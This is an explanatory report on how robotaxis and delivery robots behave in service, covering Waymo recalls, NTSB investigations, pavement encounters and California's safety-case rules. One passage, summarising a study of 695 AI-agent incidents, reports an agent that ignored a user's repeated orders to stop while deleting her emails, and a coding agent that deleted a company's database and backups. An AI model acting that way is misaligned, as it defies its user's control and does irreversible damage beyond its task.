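Emergency crews in Austin use the term "sleepers" for robotaxi passengers who fall asleep and can't be woken remotely. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026), the city recorded 99 calls about sleepers in Waymo's first nine months there, or about one every three days. A remote assistant first uses the car's speakers and interior cameras to check on the passenger. If the passenger doesn't respond, company rules often require the assistant to call 911, and if the assistant can't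 tell whether the passenger is breathing, dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Only about 3% of the calls end with a trip to the hospital.

Austin officials said that San Francisco had 250 of these incidents in 2025, though San Francisco disclosed no figure. The companies don't publish figures either, so outsiders can't work out what share of passengers fall asleep. Still, the emergency services' records provide a rough count, which most observers of these products don't have.

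The man firefighters woke in Los Angeles had finished his six-minute ride nearly an hour earlier. He paid only the original $8 fare and told reporters that the episode made him more likely to use Waymo. He is one person, but his reasoning makes sense, because a passenger who trusts somebody to check on them can safely nod off while the fire service bears most of the cost.

Companies have been quicker to change behaviour that costs them money. Waymo charges $50 for a spill that the passenger reports and $100 if the next passenger finds it first. When passengers leave a door open, it pays nearby gig workers to shut it. Closing the door, like waking a sleeping passenger, is a task that human taxi drivers used to do and that someone still has to do.

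### A more assertive robotaxi

Waymo's cars in San Francisco used to be known for driving politely. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a regular passenger recalls sitting for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it. Chris Ludwick, a product manager at Waymo, said that overly passive cars become disruptive, and that the company had to make its cars "confidently assertive" to expand in such a busy city. They will now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as most human drivers would.

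That passenger now takes Waymos downtown, although she finds that they sometimes pass closer to other cars than a person would. People outside the cars were less pleased. A Waymo accelerated as soon as one man had cleared its front, while he was still on the crosswalk. Police in San Bruno pulled a Waymo over for an illegal U-turn. Another resident repeated a friend's account of a Waymo rolling through a stop, although the company says its cars are designed to stop fully. Ludwick wouldn't discuss individual incidents, so outsiders can't tell which resulted from the new policy and which were errors.

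At least one complaint about crossings is older than Bindley's report. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) summarises a column by Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post, who in one week recorded more than a dozen Waymos failing to stop for him at a marked crosswalk. Waymo explained that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross.

This could interact badly with the caution reported in the Delft interviews. A pedestrian who isn't sure the car has seen them hangs back, the software interprets the hesitation as a decision not to cross, and the car drives on. Next time, the pedestrian hangs back further. Meanwhile, the car yields to someone who strides out without looking. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens, but both the pedestrians' caution and the software's response to hesitation have been documented.

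Complaints continued in 2026. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, reports on a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. These findings are consistent with Waymo's low crash rate, which doesn't include close calls.

The change also makes the interviews less current. Nordhoff and colleagues submitted their paper in April 2024, and 32 of their 52 participants described the cars as cautious, hesitant or strict about the rules. They had adapted to a car that Waymo has since partly replaced. Somebody would have to interview them again to find out whether the ten who took advantage of the cars' caution still do.

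### Who gives way on the pavement

*Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti, 2024) reports roughly 12 hours of filming in Milton Keynes and Northampton, where Starship's knee-high robots deliver groceries and coffee. The researchers sometimes ordered a coffee themselves and followed the robot to the customer.

Most passers-by barely looked at the delivery robots but made room for them. One person interrupted their walk to press a pedestrian crossing button for a waiting robot. The University of Nottingham's *New study finds invisible human work allows robots to deliver* describes a window cleaner who stopped work to let a robot pass, then tapped it with his foot when it slowed down.

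Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, saw much the same in Seoul, where they spent a week walking with delivery robots in each of two districts. They chose places where the robots had been running for more than a year, so the novelty would have worn off. People consistently gave way to the robots, which rarely moved aside and instead played a car horn or the polite recorded sentence in the paper's title to get people to make room. In the busier district, many people were on their phones and noticed a robot at knee height only at the last moment.

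All this would appear in a robot's log as a series of smooth deliveries. If strangers press the buttons and step aside, the company can easily overestimate what its robot manages alone, and may discover the mistake only when it expands to streets with fewer people or less helpful ones. Brown and colleagues mention earlier fieldwork in Tallinn, where passers-by freed robots stuck in snow. Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues (2023), in *Sharing the Sidewalk*, watched delivery robots during a city pilot in Pittsburgh. Brown and colleagues draw on that work in describing the many brief encounters a robot has on each journey.

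Giving way to a robot is harder for some people than for others. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) points out that delivery robots have trouble with the same pavements as people with mobility disabilities, and can become obstacles to them. Both need smooth strips of pavement and dropped kerbs, so they are especially likely to meet where there is least room to pass.

People also do things to the robots that a test plan would probably not include. In Seoul they fiddled with the antennas, and some casually opened the food compartments of robots parked outside restaurants. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), which also draws on fieldwork with delivery robots in two contrasting districts, mentions people playfully blocking them. In Britain, a pedestrian pulled a robot's antenna, and young children stood in a robot's way while inspecting it.

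That last scene looks like the start of the game the schoolchildren invented with the hypothetical delivery robot. But Pelikan and colleagues filmed on only three days, and for ethical reasons they avoided recording children where they could. Their rule is sensible, though it leaves little evidence about the people most likely to play with a robot.

### Chicago and Philadelphia

Delivery robots became a political issue in Chicago. Coco got its licence in November 2024, and Serve Robotics joined the pilot programme in September 2025. CBS News' *Chicago Ald. Daniel La Spata seeks feedback about rolling delivery robots* quotes Josh Robertson, who started a petition to pause the programme, on meeting a robot with its headlights on: "we instinctively got out of its way". That is close to what the researchers saw in Seoul. A resident in CBS News' *Chicago delivery robot pilot program expansion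 opposed by majority* says instead that the robots stop for people and move out of the way. Both could be right, because a robot can stop correctly and still leave the other person to walk around it.

When both companies asked to cover the whole 1st Ward, its alderman, Daniel La Spata, surveyed residents. More than 750 responded, and nearly 84% of them strongly opposed sharing the pavement with the robots. An average Chicago ward has about 54,000 residents, so these strong opponents amount to little more than 1% of them. People who are annoyed by something are also more likely to fill in a form about it, so although several hundred people clearly object strongly, the survey is poor evidence of what most residents think.

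La Spata refused the expansion but let Coco keep the part of the ward it already served, so the headline of Futurism's *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry* is stronger than its story supports. The citywide pilot ends in May 2027 unless the council acts. Engadget's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* groups Chicago, San Francisco and Toronto as cities with restrictions or outright bans, which blurs the difference between banning the robots and limiting where they go.

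Residents' worries about blocked pavements had some basis. In September 2026 a runner filmed several Coco robots clogging a Chicago pavement. Coco told ABC7 Chicago (*Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk*, 2026) that an error had made the robots reroute at the same time as they left their station, and that it had cleared them within minutes and since fixed the routing. A researcher walking beside one robot would probably not have foreseen this, because it took several robots to fill the pavement. Earlier that year, a Coco robot and a Serve robot had each crashed into a bus shelter.

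Engadget reports that a delivery robot hit a New Jersey man's bicycle, breaking his shoulder and injuring his head. Wheelchair users more often complain about access, and the article notes that a robot that takes up too much of the pavement may violate American disability law.

In Philadelphia, Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, stood in front of an Uber Eats robot on her way home from a flu jab and refused to move. Police arrested her and cited her for disorderly conduct, according to Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*. She had been blocking the robots for months, usually for 10 to 15 minutes at a time. She was protesting over jobs, privacy and the use of public space, and she plans to continue.

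The makers' experiments could hardly have predicted Marvin's behavior. People who block a robot for fun may get bored, and those who do it to save time will stop when it no longer saves any. Neither explanation fits Marvin, who gives up her own time to block the robot. Making the robot more capable might only give her more reasons to object.

Her case also showed a gap between law and practice. Pennsylvania has classed these robots as pedestrians since 2020, but the same law requires them to yield to people on foot and cyclists. Observers in Seoul, at least, saw people do most of the yielding.

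### From sightings to rates

A short observation can easily miss something that happens to a fleet every day. Suppose a wheelchair user and a robot meet on a pavement too narrow for both once in every 100 hours of robot operation. A team that films robots for 12 hours, as in the British study, has about an 11% chance of seeing such a meeting. Serve runs 50 robots in Chicago. If each worked eight hours a day, they would have four such meetings a day, on average.

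Together, bystanders with phones cover far more hours than researchers do, and researchers have begun to use what they post. *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users* (2024) analyses videos of delivery robots that members of the public put online. A clip can show that something is possible, and a hundred similar clips suggest that it isn't a freak event. But hardly anyone uploads a robot passing without incident, so researchers can't tell from the clips whether the event happens on one delivery in fifty or one in fifty thousand. People also tend to post what is funny or dramatic, so a video of a wheelchair user turning off the pavement as soon as a robot appears at the far end of the street is unlikely to be posted.

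Counting every encounter in one place for a fixed time would help. *Robots Among Us* did this on a small scale, tallying how robots and people moved around each other during an hour in a shared space. Companies could do it far more thoroughly because their robots already film nearly every encounter. Each month, they could draw a few thousand encounters at random and have someone independent classify them, including those in which the robot did nothing wrong. That would show how often robots cause detours or block wheelchairs, and whether the rate is rising. Wheelchair users who turn off early to avoid a robot would still be too far from the camera, so companies would also have to ask local residents.

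### Inside the home

Anyone can follow a robot down a street, but an observer needs an invitation to watch one in a home, and the family will probably tidy up before the visit. This is a problem because tidying for the robot may be the adaptation the observer came to study.

Cleaning robots can create work for the people around them. The simplest example is a robot vacuum, whose owner soon learns to lift cables and socks off the floor before it starts. Professional cleaners do similar work at the airport that Brown and colleagues studied. They sweep under the benches, where the robots can't reach, and sometimes go back over floor that a robot has already mopped. Measuring only the robots' output would leave out this work.

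There is very little public evidence about how people live with humanoids. Segal reports in *1X* that NEO's makers gave an early version, unveiled in August 2024, to test users and their own staff, and used their feedback in the next one. He describes improvements in reliability and ease of manufacture, but does not say whether those households moved furniture, kept children out of certain rooms or stopped cooking while the robot was working.

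Those changes would affect the robot too. 1X wants NEO to learn from real homes because they are varied and unpredictable. If families clear the floor and shut the children out before every chore, the robot's training data will come from homes that are tidier and emptier than usual, and its record will look better than it should. It will then be least prepared when someone who doesn't know the routine, such as a visiting grandparent, asks it to fetch something from a room full of toys.

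A researcher could detect some of the work people do to prepare a room for a robot by photographing the room just before each chore, in the first week and again after six months, and asking who had prepared it. The company might learn as much from the chores people have stopped giving the robot.

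## What investigations of failures in service have found

Somebody watching a robot on the street can see what people do around it, but not what its software or the company's staff are doing. An investigator works backwards from a single failure, using the company's video, messages and software history. Two federal bodies do much of this work on American roads. NHTSA's investigations can end in a recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is not a regulator, establishes the probable cause of an accident or near miss and recommends changes that nobody has to adopt. Its published findings on Waymo's school bus violations are still preliminary. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

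### A wrong answer from Michigan

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights flashed, and it extended two stop arms, signs that swing out from the side of a bus to tell drivers to wait. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before the assistant replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, without a crash.

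The design assumed that when the software was uncertain, a person looking through the cameras would judge the situation better. In this case the software had correctly stopped, which four human drivers had failed to do, but the person overrode the stop.

NTSB has not explained why the assistant answered "No", and the two explanations given here are guesses. The wording may have contributed, because it combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, and "No" could answer either. The assistant may also have seen other cars driving past and concluded that nobody had to wait.

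Waymo could have tested for this kind of error before relying on its assistants' answers, by showing them recordings of school buses, some loading students and some merely parked, and counting the mistakes. A few hundred recordings would probably have exposed a mistake that assistants make once in 100 answers. The test would have been close to their real work, which also takes place on a screen.

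### The school bus recall

A month earlier, Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles after its cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for school buses in the autumn of 2025 and then drove on while the buses were still loading or unloading. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that it had designed its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. This is a sensible aim, since a robotaxi that blocks a bus or an ambulance can do harm. But a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to clear the road.

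The courtesy feature had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. Then a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the cars began to treat a bus that was loading children as one that was trying to leave. An engineer who reviewed the courtesy feature or the new prediction method separately might have found nothing wrong, much as with the anti-theft device and the ferry.

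Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and its monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, after noticing that such events had become more common. They updated the cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case.

A simulator could probably have exposed the problem sooner. Replayed traffic would have been realistic enough here, because a bus loading children stays where it is whatever the car does. Engineers could have run the old and new software through every school bus stop the fleet had recorded and looked for differences. Waymo has not said publicly whether it did this.

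Koopman points out that either Waymo's cars had been passing school buses all along, and the company should have known, or the behaviour was new and was not caught in validation. In the second case, millions of safe miles with earlier software were little evidence of how the new software would behave around buses. Waymo's filing supports the second explanation, but perhaps not for every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025) reports six incidents in that city since May. It doesn't date them all, but any that happened before the August release must have had another cause.

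### Violations after the fix

CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that the Austin school district told reporters in early December of a 20th violation, which came after Waymo said it had fixed the software. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students were getting on and off buses. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it would agree. Waymo refused, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that more violations followed in December and January and on 25 March 2026.

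In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after 17 November 2025, by which date every car had the fix.

One likely reason is that the recall removed only one of several things that can cause a car to pass a school bus. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, while the Austin and Atlanta school districts had together reported 26 incidents by early December. These figures aren't directly comparable, because an incident doesn't always lead to a citation, but the gap is wide enough to suggest other causes. The January failure in Austin certainly had another cause, since changing the car's priorities could not have corrected the assistant's answer.

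Waymo's behaviour seems to have improved eventually. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the company told Reuters it had received no citations since March 2026. About 20 school weeks passed between then and the November inquiry. Austin alone had recorded more than one violation a week in the autumn of 2025, so 20 weeks without a citation would be almost impossible if nothing had changed. By the rule of three, though, that record is still compatible with an average of one violation every seven weeks, and it doesn't cover violations for which nobody issued a citation.

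### Freeway lanes closed by cones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. The following April, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that separated open lanes from closed ones. Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News that his car sped up among construction signs that month with police ahead (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The police chased it until it left the highway for a residential neighbourhood.

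Waymo stopped driving on freeways and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company said the cars had failed to recognise a construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

Waymo has not published how its cars weigh one hazard against another, but a simplified example shows how a car avoiding danger can end up in a closed lane. Suppose a truck brakes ahead, and the software gives staying behind it a danger score of 5. The car could instead steer through a gap between the cones. The software estimates a 20% chance that the lane beyond is closed, and gives driving in a closed lane a score of 10. The gap's expected score is 20% of 10, or 2, so the car goes through it.

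Engineers can raise the score for a closed lane to 40. The gap now scores 8, and the car stays behind the truck. But at the next site the cones are further apart, and the software estimates only a 10% chance that the lane is closed, so the gap scores 4 and the car drives in again. Better priorities help only if the car also recognises the closure. Engineers also cannot forbid the car from entering closed lanes altogether, because swerving into an empty one is sometimes the safest way to avoid a crash.

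Waymo's fix addressed both causes. It improved recognition, gave construction zones more weight and slowed any car that detected it might be in one. The company also changed how it identified planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help. Waymo says it returned to freeways on 25 June, but Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* puts the return in July, perhaps because passengers returned later than the cars.

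The fix did not prevent further incidents. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, Waymo later reported eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) describes three cars that drove into a construction zone on 5 November. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department noted the new incidents had come despite an earlier restriction and the corrections made after May. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide.

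On 20 November Waymo announced another recall, of 4,488 vehicles. It had no software fix ready, so it kept the cars off freeways in the meantime. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* quotes the company as reporting no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes.

The 13 spring entries in Waymo's own filing happened on three days, with one car on the first, five on the second and seven on the third. These dates suggest that the episodes were connected, although Waymo described them as "largely isolated incidents", according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, so their failures are less independent of one another than human drivers' lapses of attention.

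This clustering also makes it harder to tell whether a fix has worked. Suppose a fleet meets a closure that confuses its software about once every two weeks. Even if a fix did nothing, there would be about a 12% chance of a month without another incident. The company would need six weeks without an incident to be 95% confident that the fix had helped at all, and about 60 to be equally confident that it had removed nine-tenths of the problem. Simulation can shorten the wait, but only for the kinds of closure that engineers think to include.

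Earlier tests could have revealed at least part of the danger. Road authorities plan many closures in advance, so a company can check its routes against their schedules. Testers could also have set out cones on a closed track, but a car might well have passed that test if nothing in its own lane gave it a reason to swerve. The testers would have had to think of combining the cones with the braking truck.

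### Police officers as traffic signals

On 6 November, the day after the three cars entered the construction zone, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to get past a police traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, so that nobody can overtake and a crew further ahead can clear the road. Hogan had never heard of the practice before moving to California and found it confusing at first, but slowed down anyway because the officers probably didn't want anyone to pass them.

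*Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that several officers had to block the Waymo with their cars before it stayed back, and that they had no contact with the company during the incident. The officers had assumed any driver would understand them. Waymo hasn't explained how its software classified the patrol cars. If it classified them as slow traffic, overtaking would have been the normal response.

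The other recall that Waymo announced on 20 November concerned police officers on foot. AutoSpies summarises the filing, which describes a crash on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. The Waymo stopped when an officer signalled to it. Then passing traffic hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a report from Austin that probably describes the same crash. In that report, the Waymo was travelling at 8 miles an hour and the company reported no injuries.

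The car behaved as though the officer's order to stop had lapsed when the officer disappeared from view, whereas a human driver knows that the order still applies after a bus has driven between them and the officer. Testing whether the car recognised a raised palm would not have revealed this fault, because the car did recognise the signal. To find it, testers would have had to hide the officer after the signal was given. Waymo began sending out a correction in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November.

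School bus stop arms, cones, weaving patrol cars and raised palms all suspend a rule that normally applies. They close an open lane or make a driver wait when the road is clear. Drivers rarely see these exceptions, and the people who create them often improvise. A fleet can therefore drive millions of miles and still have little experience of any particular one.

### Three earlier cases

Even before robotaxis became common, some backup arrangements did not work as intended. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* (2026) lists two completed investigations, one of a shuttle in Las Vegas and one of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona. A third well-known case involved Cruise, a rival of Waymo, in San Francisco.

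| Case | What the design assumed | What happened | Could a test have shown it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, November 2017 | A shuttle that stops is safe | On its first day carrying passengers, the shuttle stopped for a reversing truck, whose driver kept going and hit it | Yes, by reversing a truck towards it on a closed site |
| Tempe, March 2018 | A safety driver will catch what the software misses | The car killed a woman walking her bicycle across the road while its safety driver was looking away | Yes for the software, by using a dummy away from a crosswalk. Research on vigilance had already given warning about the driver |
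| San Francisco, October 2023 | After a collision, a car should pull over | A human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her as it pulled over | Only if somebody had thought of a person trapped underneath |

Moving would have been safer for the shuttle in Las Vegas, but the robotaxi in San Francisco should have stayed where it was. Makers therefore can't choose one response that is always safe. The designers of the humanoid with the hot pan had the same problem.

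According to a California State Assembly analysis, Cruise lost both its permit to carry the public without a driver and its permit to test without one. In Tempe, the NTSB examined the car and the safety driver, but also how Uber supervised its drivers, the company's safety culture, and state and federal policy on testing. This breadth is one of the main advantages of an investigation over a table of crashes, which contains nothing about how a company treats its test drivers.

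Backup staff can also fail because too many cars need them at once, as happened during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025. According to an account filed with the CPUC, the state's utilities regulator, some traffic signals were dark by noon, but Waymo's cars got through them without notable trouble for the first few hours. Requests for help rose far above their usual level only at about 5 p.m., when responses also slowed, so anyone who had assessed the arrangement at 4 p.m. would probably have considered it a success.

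### A study of 695 incidents

A single case can't show whether other products fail in the same ways. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in 695 incidents involving AI agents. They define an agent as a system that takes in information, reasons about it and acts towards a user's goal. Most of their examples involve chatbots, coding assistants or other software, but one is a fatal crash in a partially automated Tesla.

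They started with 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents and searched for those that might involve an agent. They then checked 950 candidates against the original news reports and dropped cases in which no agent had failed in its dealings with people. From the remaining 695, they developed 12 kinds of failure in three stages:

| Stage | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|
| While the agent is working | People don't know what role it has; can't tell where its information comes from; can't see what it is doing; can't steer it; or find that it has gone beyond their request |
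| When something goes wrong | Nobody notices; nobody has time to step in; an attempt to stop it or hand over to a person fails; or nobody can repair the damage |
| Over time | Its behaviour drifts; its authority spreads beyond the original purpose; or people come to depend on it too much |

All 12 kinds occurred both when a person took part in every step and when the agent worked largely alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends critically on the deployment configuration, meaning how much the agent does between points of human involvement. In one case, a user watched an agent start deleting her emails and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it carried on and had deleted more than 200 by the time she reached her computer and shut it down. In another, a coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds, which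 would have left no time to react even for a user who could see everything it did.

The robotaxi cases fit this conclusion. The officers at the traffic break could see what the Waymo was doing, but had no way to stop it except with their own cars. In Austin, Waymo might have prevented the violation by keeping the same car and software but changing the configuration so that a second assistant had to confirm any answer that would send the car past a possible school bus.

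Wang and colleagues are also sceptical of approval steps, in which the agent must ask a person before acting. The person may approve without really checking, and the question to Michigan shows that such a step can even turn a correct decision into a wrong one. They are just as wary of a long run without trouble. The Tesla driver had used the system regularly for months. On his final trip it was on for 37 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite repeated warnings. One would expect this from Bainbridge's argument.

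The evidence for the claim about configurations is still indirect. The researchers compared incidents that differed in model, task and user as well as configuration, so they can't isolate the effect of configuration. An experiment that gave one agent the same task under several configurations would be a better test.

Their collection is also incomplete. When they checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, they missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of all the relevant ones in the databases. Reassuringly, all 23 fitted the existing 12 kinds. The counts are less useful because the databases contain only incidents that somebody made public. For example, agents working largely alone account for 54 of the 60 cases in which nobody had time to step in, but that share could differ among all incidents. Wang and colleagues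 therefore draw no conclusions about how common each kind is.

### Missing encounters and hindsight

Investigations of robotaxis have the same difficulty establishing how often failures occur. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. Without that number, nobody can calculate a rate from the 26 incidents. Waymo's low average crash rate doesn't help estimate it, because none of the school bus violations in its recall filing involved a collision.

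Koopman estimates that Waymo's record around school buses was perhaps 10 times worse than that of human drivers, but calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure. Human drivers committed five of the six violations at the stop on the morning of 12 January. That one stop is too little evidence to compare Waymo with human drivers, particularly since NTSB chose to describe it because a Waymo had broken the law there.

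The number of known violations also depends on how they are detected. Austin's buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing them, while Atlanta relies on witnesses. Koopman considers this the main reason most of the reports came from Austin. A city without cameras may have as many violations as Austin even if none are reported.

Hindsight is harder to correct for. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old girl who had got out of a car near her school and crossed quickly between queued vehicles. She had minor injuries. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo was travelling at 17 miles an hour where the limit was 25.

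Anyone who knows that a girl was about to run out will think 17 miles an hour was too fast. A car braking hard needs about 4 metres to stop from that speed, and less than 1.5 metres from 10 miles an hour. Somebody who saw only the seconds before she appeared might have thought the speed was careful, as it was well below the limit. But it was 8:30 in the morning, the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, and a careful driver would have expected children. Investigators could test their judgement by stopping the video just before the girl appears and asking experienced drivers who don't know the outcome how fast they would go.

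The same caution applies to claims that an earlier test would have revealed a failure. The right test is easy to describe once the cause is known, so it is fairer to ask whether a competent team would have planned it beforehand. Such a team would surely have tested for school buses, since all 50 states require drivers to stop for them. It should also have tested for lanes closed by cones, and if it had consulted California's highway police, it would have heard about traffic breaks. It is much harder to blame a team for not anticipating an officer who disappears behind passing traffic, or a pedestrian whom another driver hits and throws under the car.

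## How evidence is used to decide on wide release

The decision on wide release has to be made while some hazards are still unknown, such as an officer hidden by passing traffic. By then the company has a hazard analysis, some experiments, simulation results and a limited record on the road. None of these is enough alone, so regulators increasingly ask the company to combine them in a written argument called a safety case.

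### What a safety case contains

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "our cars can carry passengers on this county's freeways without unreasonable risk". Nobody can test a claim that broad, so the company keeps dividing it into narrower claims until it has evidence for each. It must also argue that the narrow claims add up to the broad one. For example, if the company shows that its cars recognise cones and obey police officers, a reviewer should still ask what the cars do when the wind has blown the cones over.

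The company also states its assumptions and chooses indicators, which are measurements that will show during use when an assumption has failed. Suppose it assumes that on 98% of freeway miles, the driver behind its car will leave a gap of at least one second, as recordings of ordinary traffic suggest. If the cars measure this gap and the share of miles with a shorter one rises from 2% to 4% in three months, the assumption has failed. The company then has to reconsider every claim that relied on it, even if there have been no collisions.

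GlobalAutoRegs summarises European Commission research on such indicators, which used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance from the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, which means that, given one example of each, it would correctly identify the crash about 88% of the time. That may be good enough to follow a trend across a fleet, but it would be a poor warning of any single crash, because normal driving is so much more common that most alarms would be false.

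The main weakness of a safety case is that its author wants permission to release the product. Outside reviewers can check its claims, but they may not notice if one is missing. The makers of the delivery robot could write a tidy case that never mentions wheelchairs.

### A sketch for freeways

Suppose a company that runs robotaxis on city streets wants to add freeways. Its safety case might include these claims:

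| Claim | Evidence before release | Strength | Sign in use that the claim is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car can stop from 65 miles an hour within the distance its sensors cover | Track tests | Strong | Emergency stops that end closer to the obstacle than planned |
| The car recognises a closed lane and keeps out | Staged closures, simulation, road authorities' schedules | Moderate | Any entry into a closed lane |
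| Remote assistants answer correctly, even when many cars ask at once | Recorded scenes with known answers, rehearsals with a flood of requests | Moderate | Wrong answers or longer waits |
| Drivers behind leave enough room to react when the car slows | Recordings of ordinary traffic, rear-end crashes on city streets | Weak | More close following |
| Police and road crews use signals that the car understands | Interviews with highway police, staged traffic breaks | Weak | An officer has to block or chase a car |
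| Passengers stay inside if the car stops on the hard shoulder | Hardly any | Weak | A door opens on a freeway |

The weak claims are all about what other people will do. Before release, hardly anyone has driven behind a driverless car on a freeway, so the company has to rely on evidence from slower streets. It has even less evidence about passengers. It could tell volunteers to stay inside a parked car on a test track, but they might behave differently on a freeway, where a truck could pass a metre from the door.

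The company can respond by relying less on the weak claims. If a car with a minor fault drives to the next exit instead of stopping on the shoulder, few passengers will have to choose whether to get out, so the company doesn't need to know precisely how many would.

### California's permits

Under rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted on 28 April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver, and then without one, before it can apply to offer a commercial service (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Tests of ordinary cars must cover at least 50,000 miles in each phase, and the company must submit a safety case. Robotaxi companies must also meet separate requirements from the state's utilities regulator, as the law firm Covington notes in *California's new AV rules open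 door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026).

Fifty thousand test miles are too few to prove much about crashes. Average human drivers have about four police-reportable crashes per million miles, which gives them an 82% chance of driving that far without one. The test miles are more useful for finding out what kinds of problems occur, so the decision on wide release has to rest mainly on the safety case.

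California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company that wants to add freeways to the roads its vehicles use to update its safety case and drive at least 25,000 test miles. Suppose a test car meets a coned-off lane once every 5,000 miles and mishandles one closure in ten. Over 25,000 miles it would meet five closures and have a 59% chance of handling them all without a mistake.

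A company also needs an amended permit to operate in new areas or at different hours, to drop a restriction such as one on driving in fog, or to raise its top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. California's list of such changes does not include new software. The software release that led Waymo's cars to drive past school buses in other states made none of the listed changes, so similar rules in those states would not have required Waymo to apply again.

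The DMV now collects reports of hard braking and stuck vehicles, which cover some of the harm that crash counts leave out. The application would not show whether pedestrians had started to behave differently.

If something goes wrong, the DMV can reduce the fleet, bar certain roads or weather, or require a test driver in the car again, without suspending the whole permit. November's freeway ban was one such restriction. To get a restriction lifted, a company submits data on how it has addressed the problem. The rules don't specify a number of incident-free miles, so officials have to judge when the company has gone long enough without an incident.

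### Recalls first, standards later

The American federal government mostly acts after release. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, whereas European authorities check vehicles before sale. The law review article *Regulating Robotaxis* calls this difference real but often overstated. It also describes a 2022 UN resolution about taking scientific evidence into account when introducing new technology. Both delegations accepted the wording, but the Americans took it to mean that regulation should follow real-world data, and the Europeans took it to mean that regulation should come before the data.

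Federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, but not how well software drives. On 30 July 2026, NHTSA said it would speed up the first performance standards for automated vehicles through a three-year, $5 million consortium (*Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*). The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* reports that the campaign group Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety replied that the consortium should not replace binding federal requirements.

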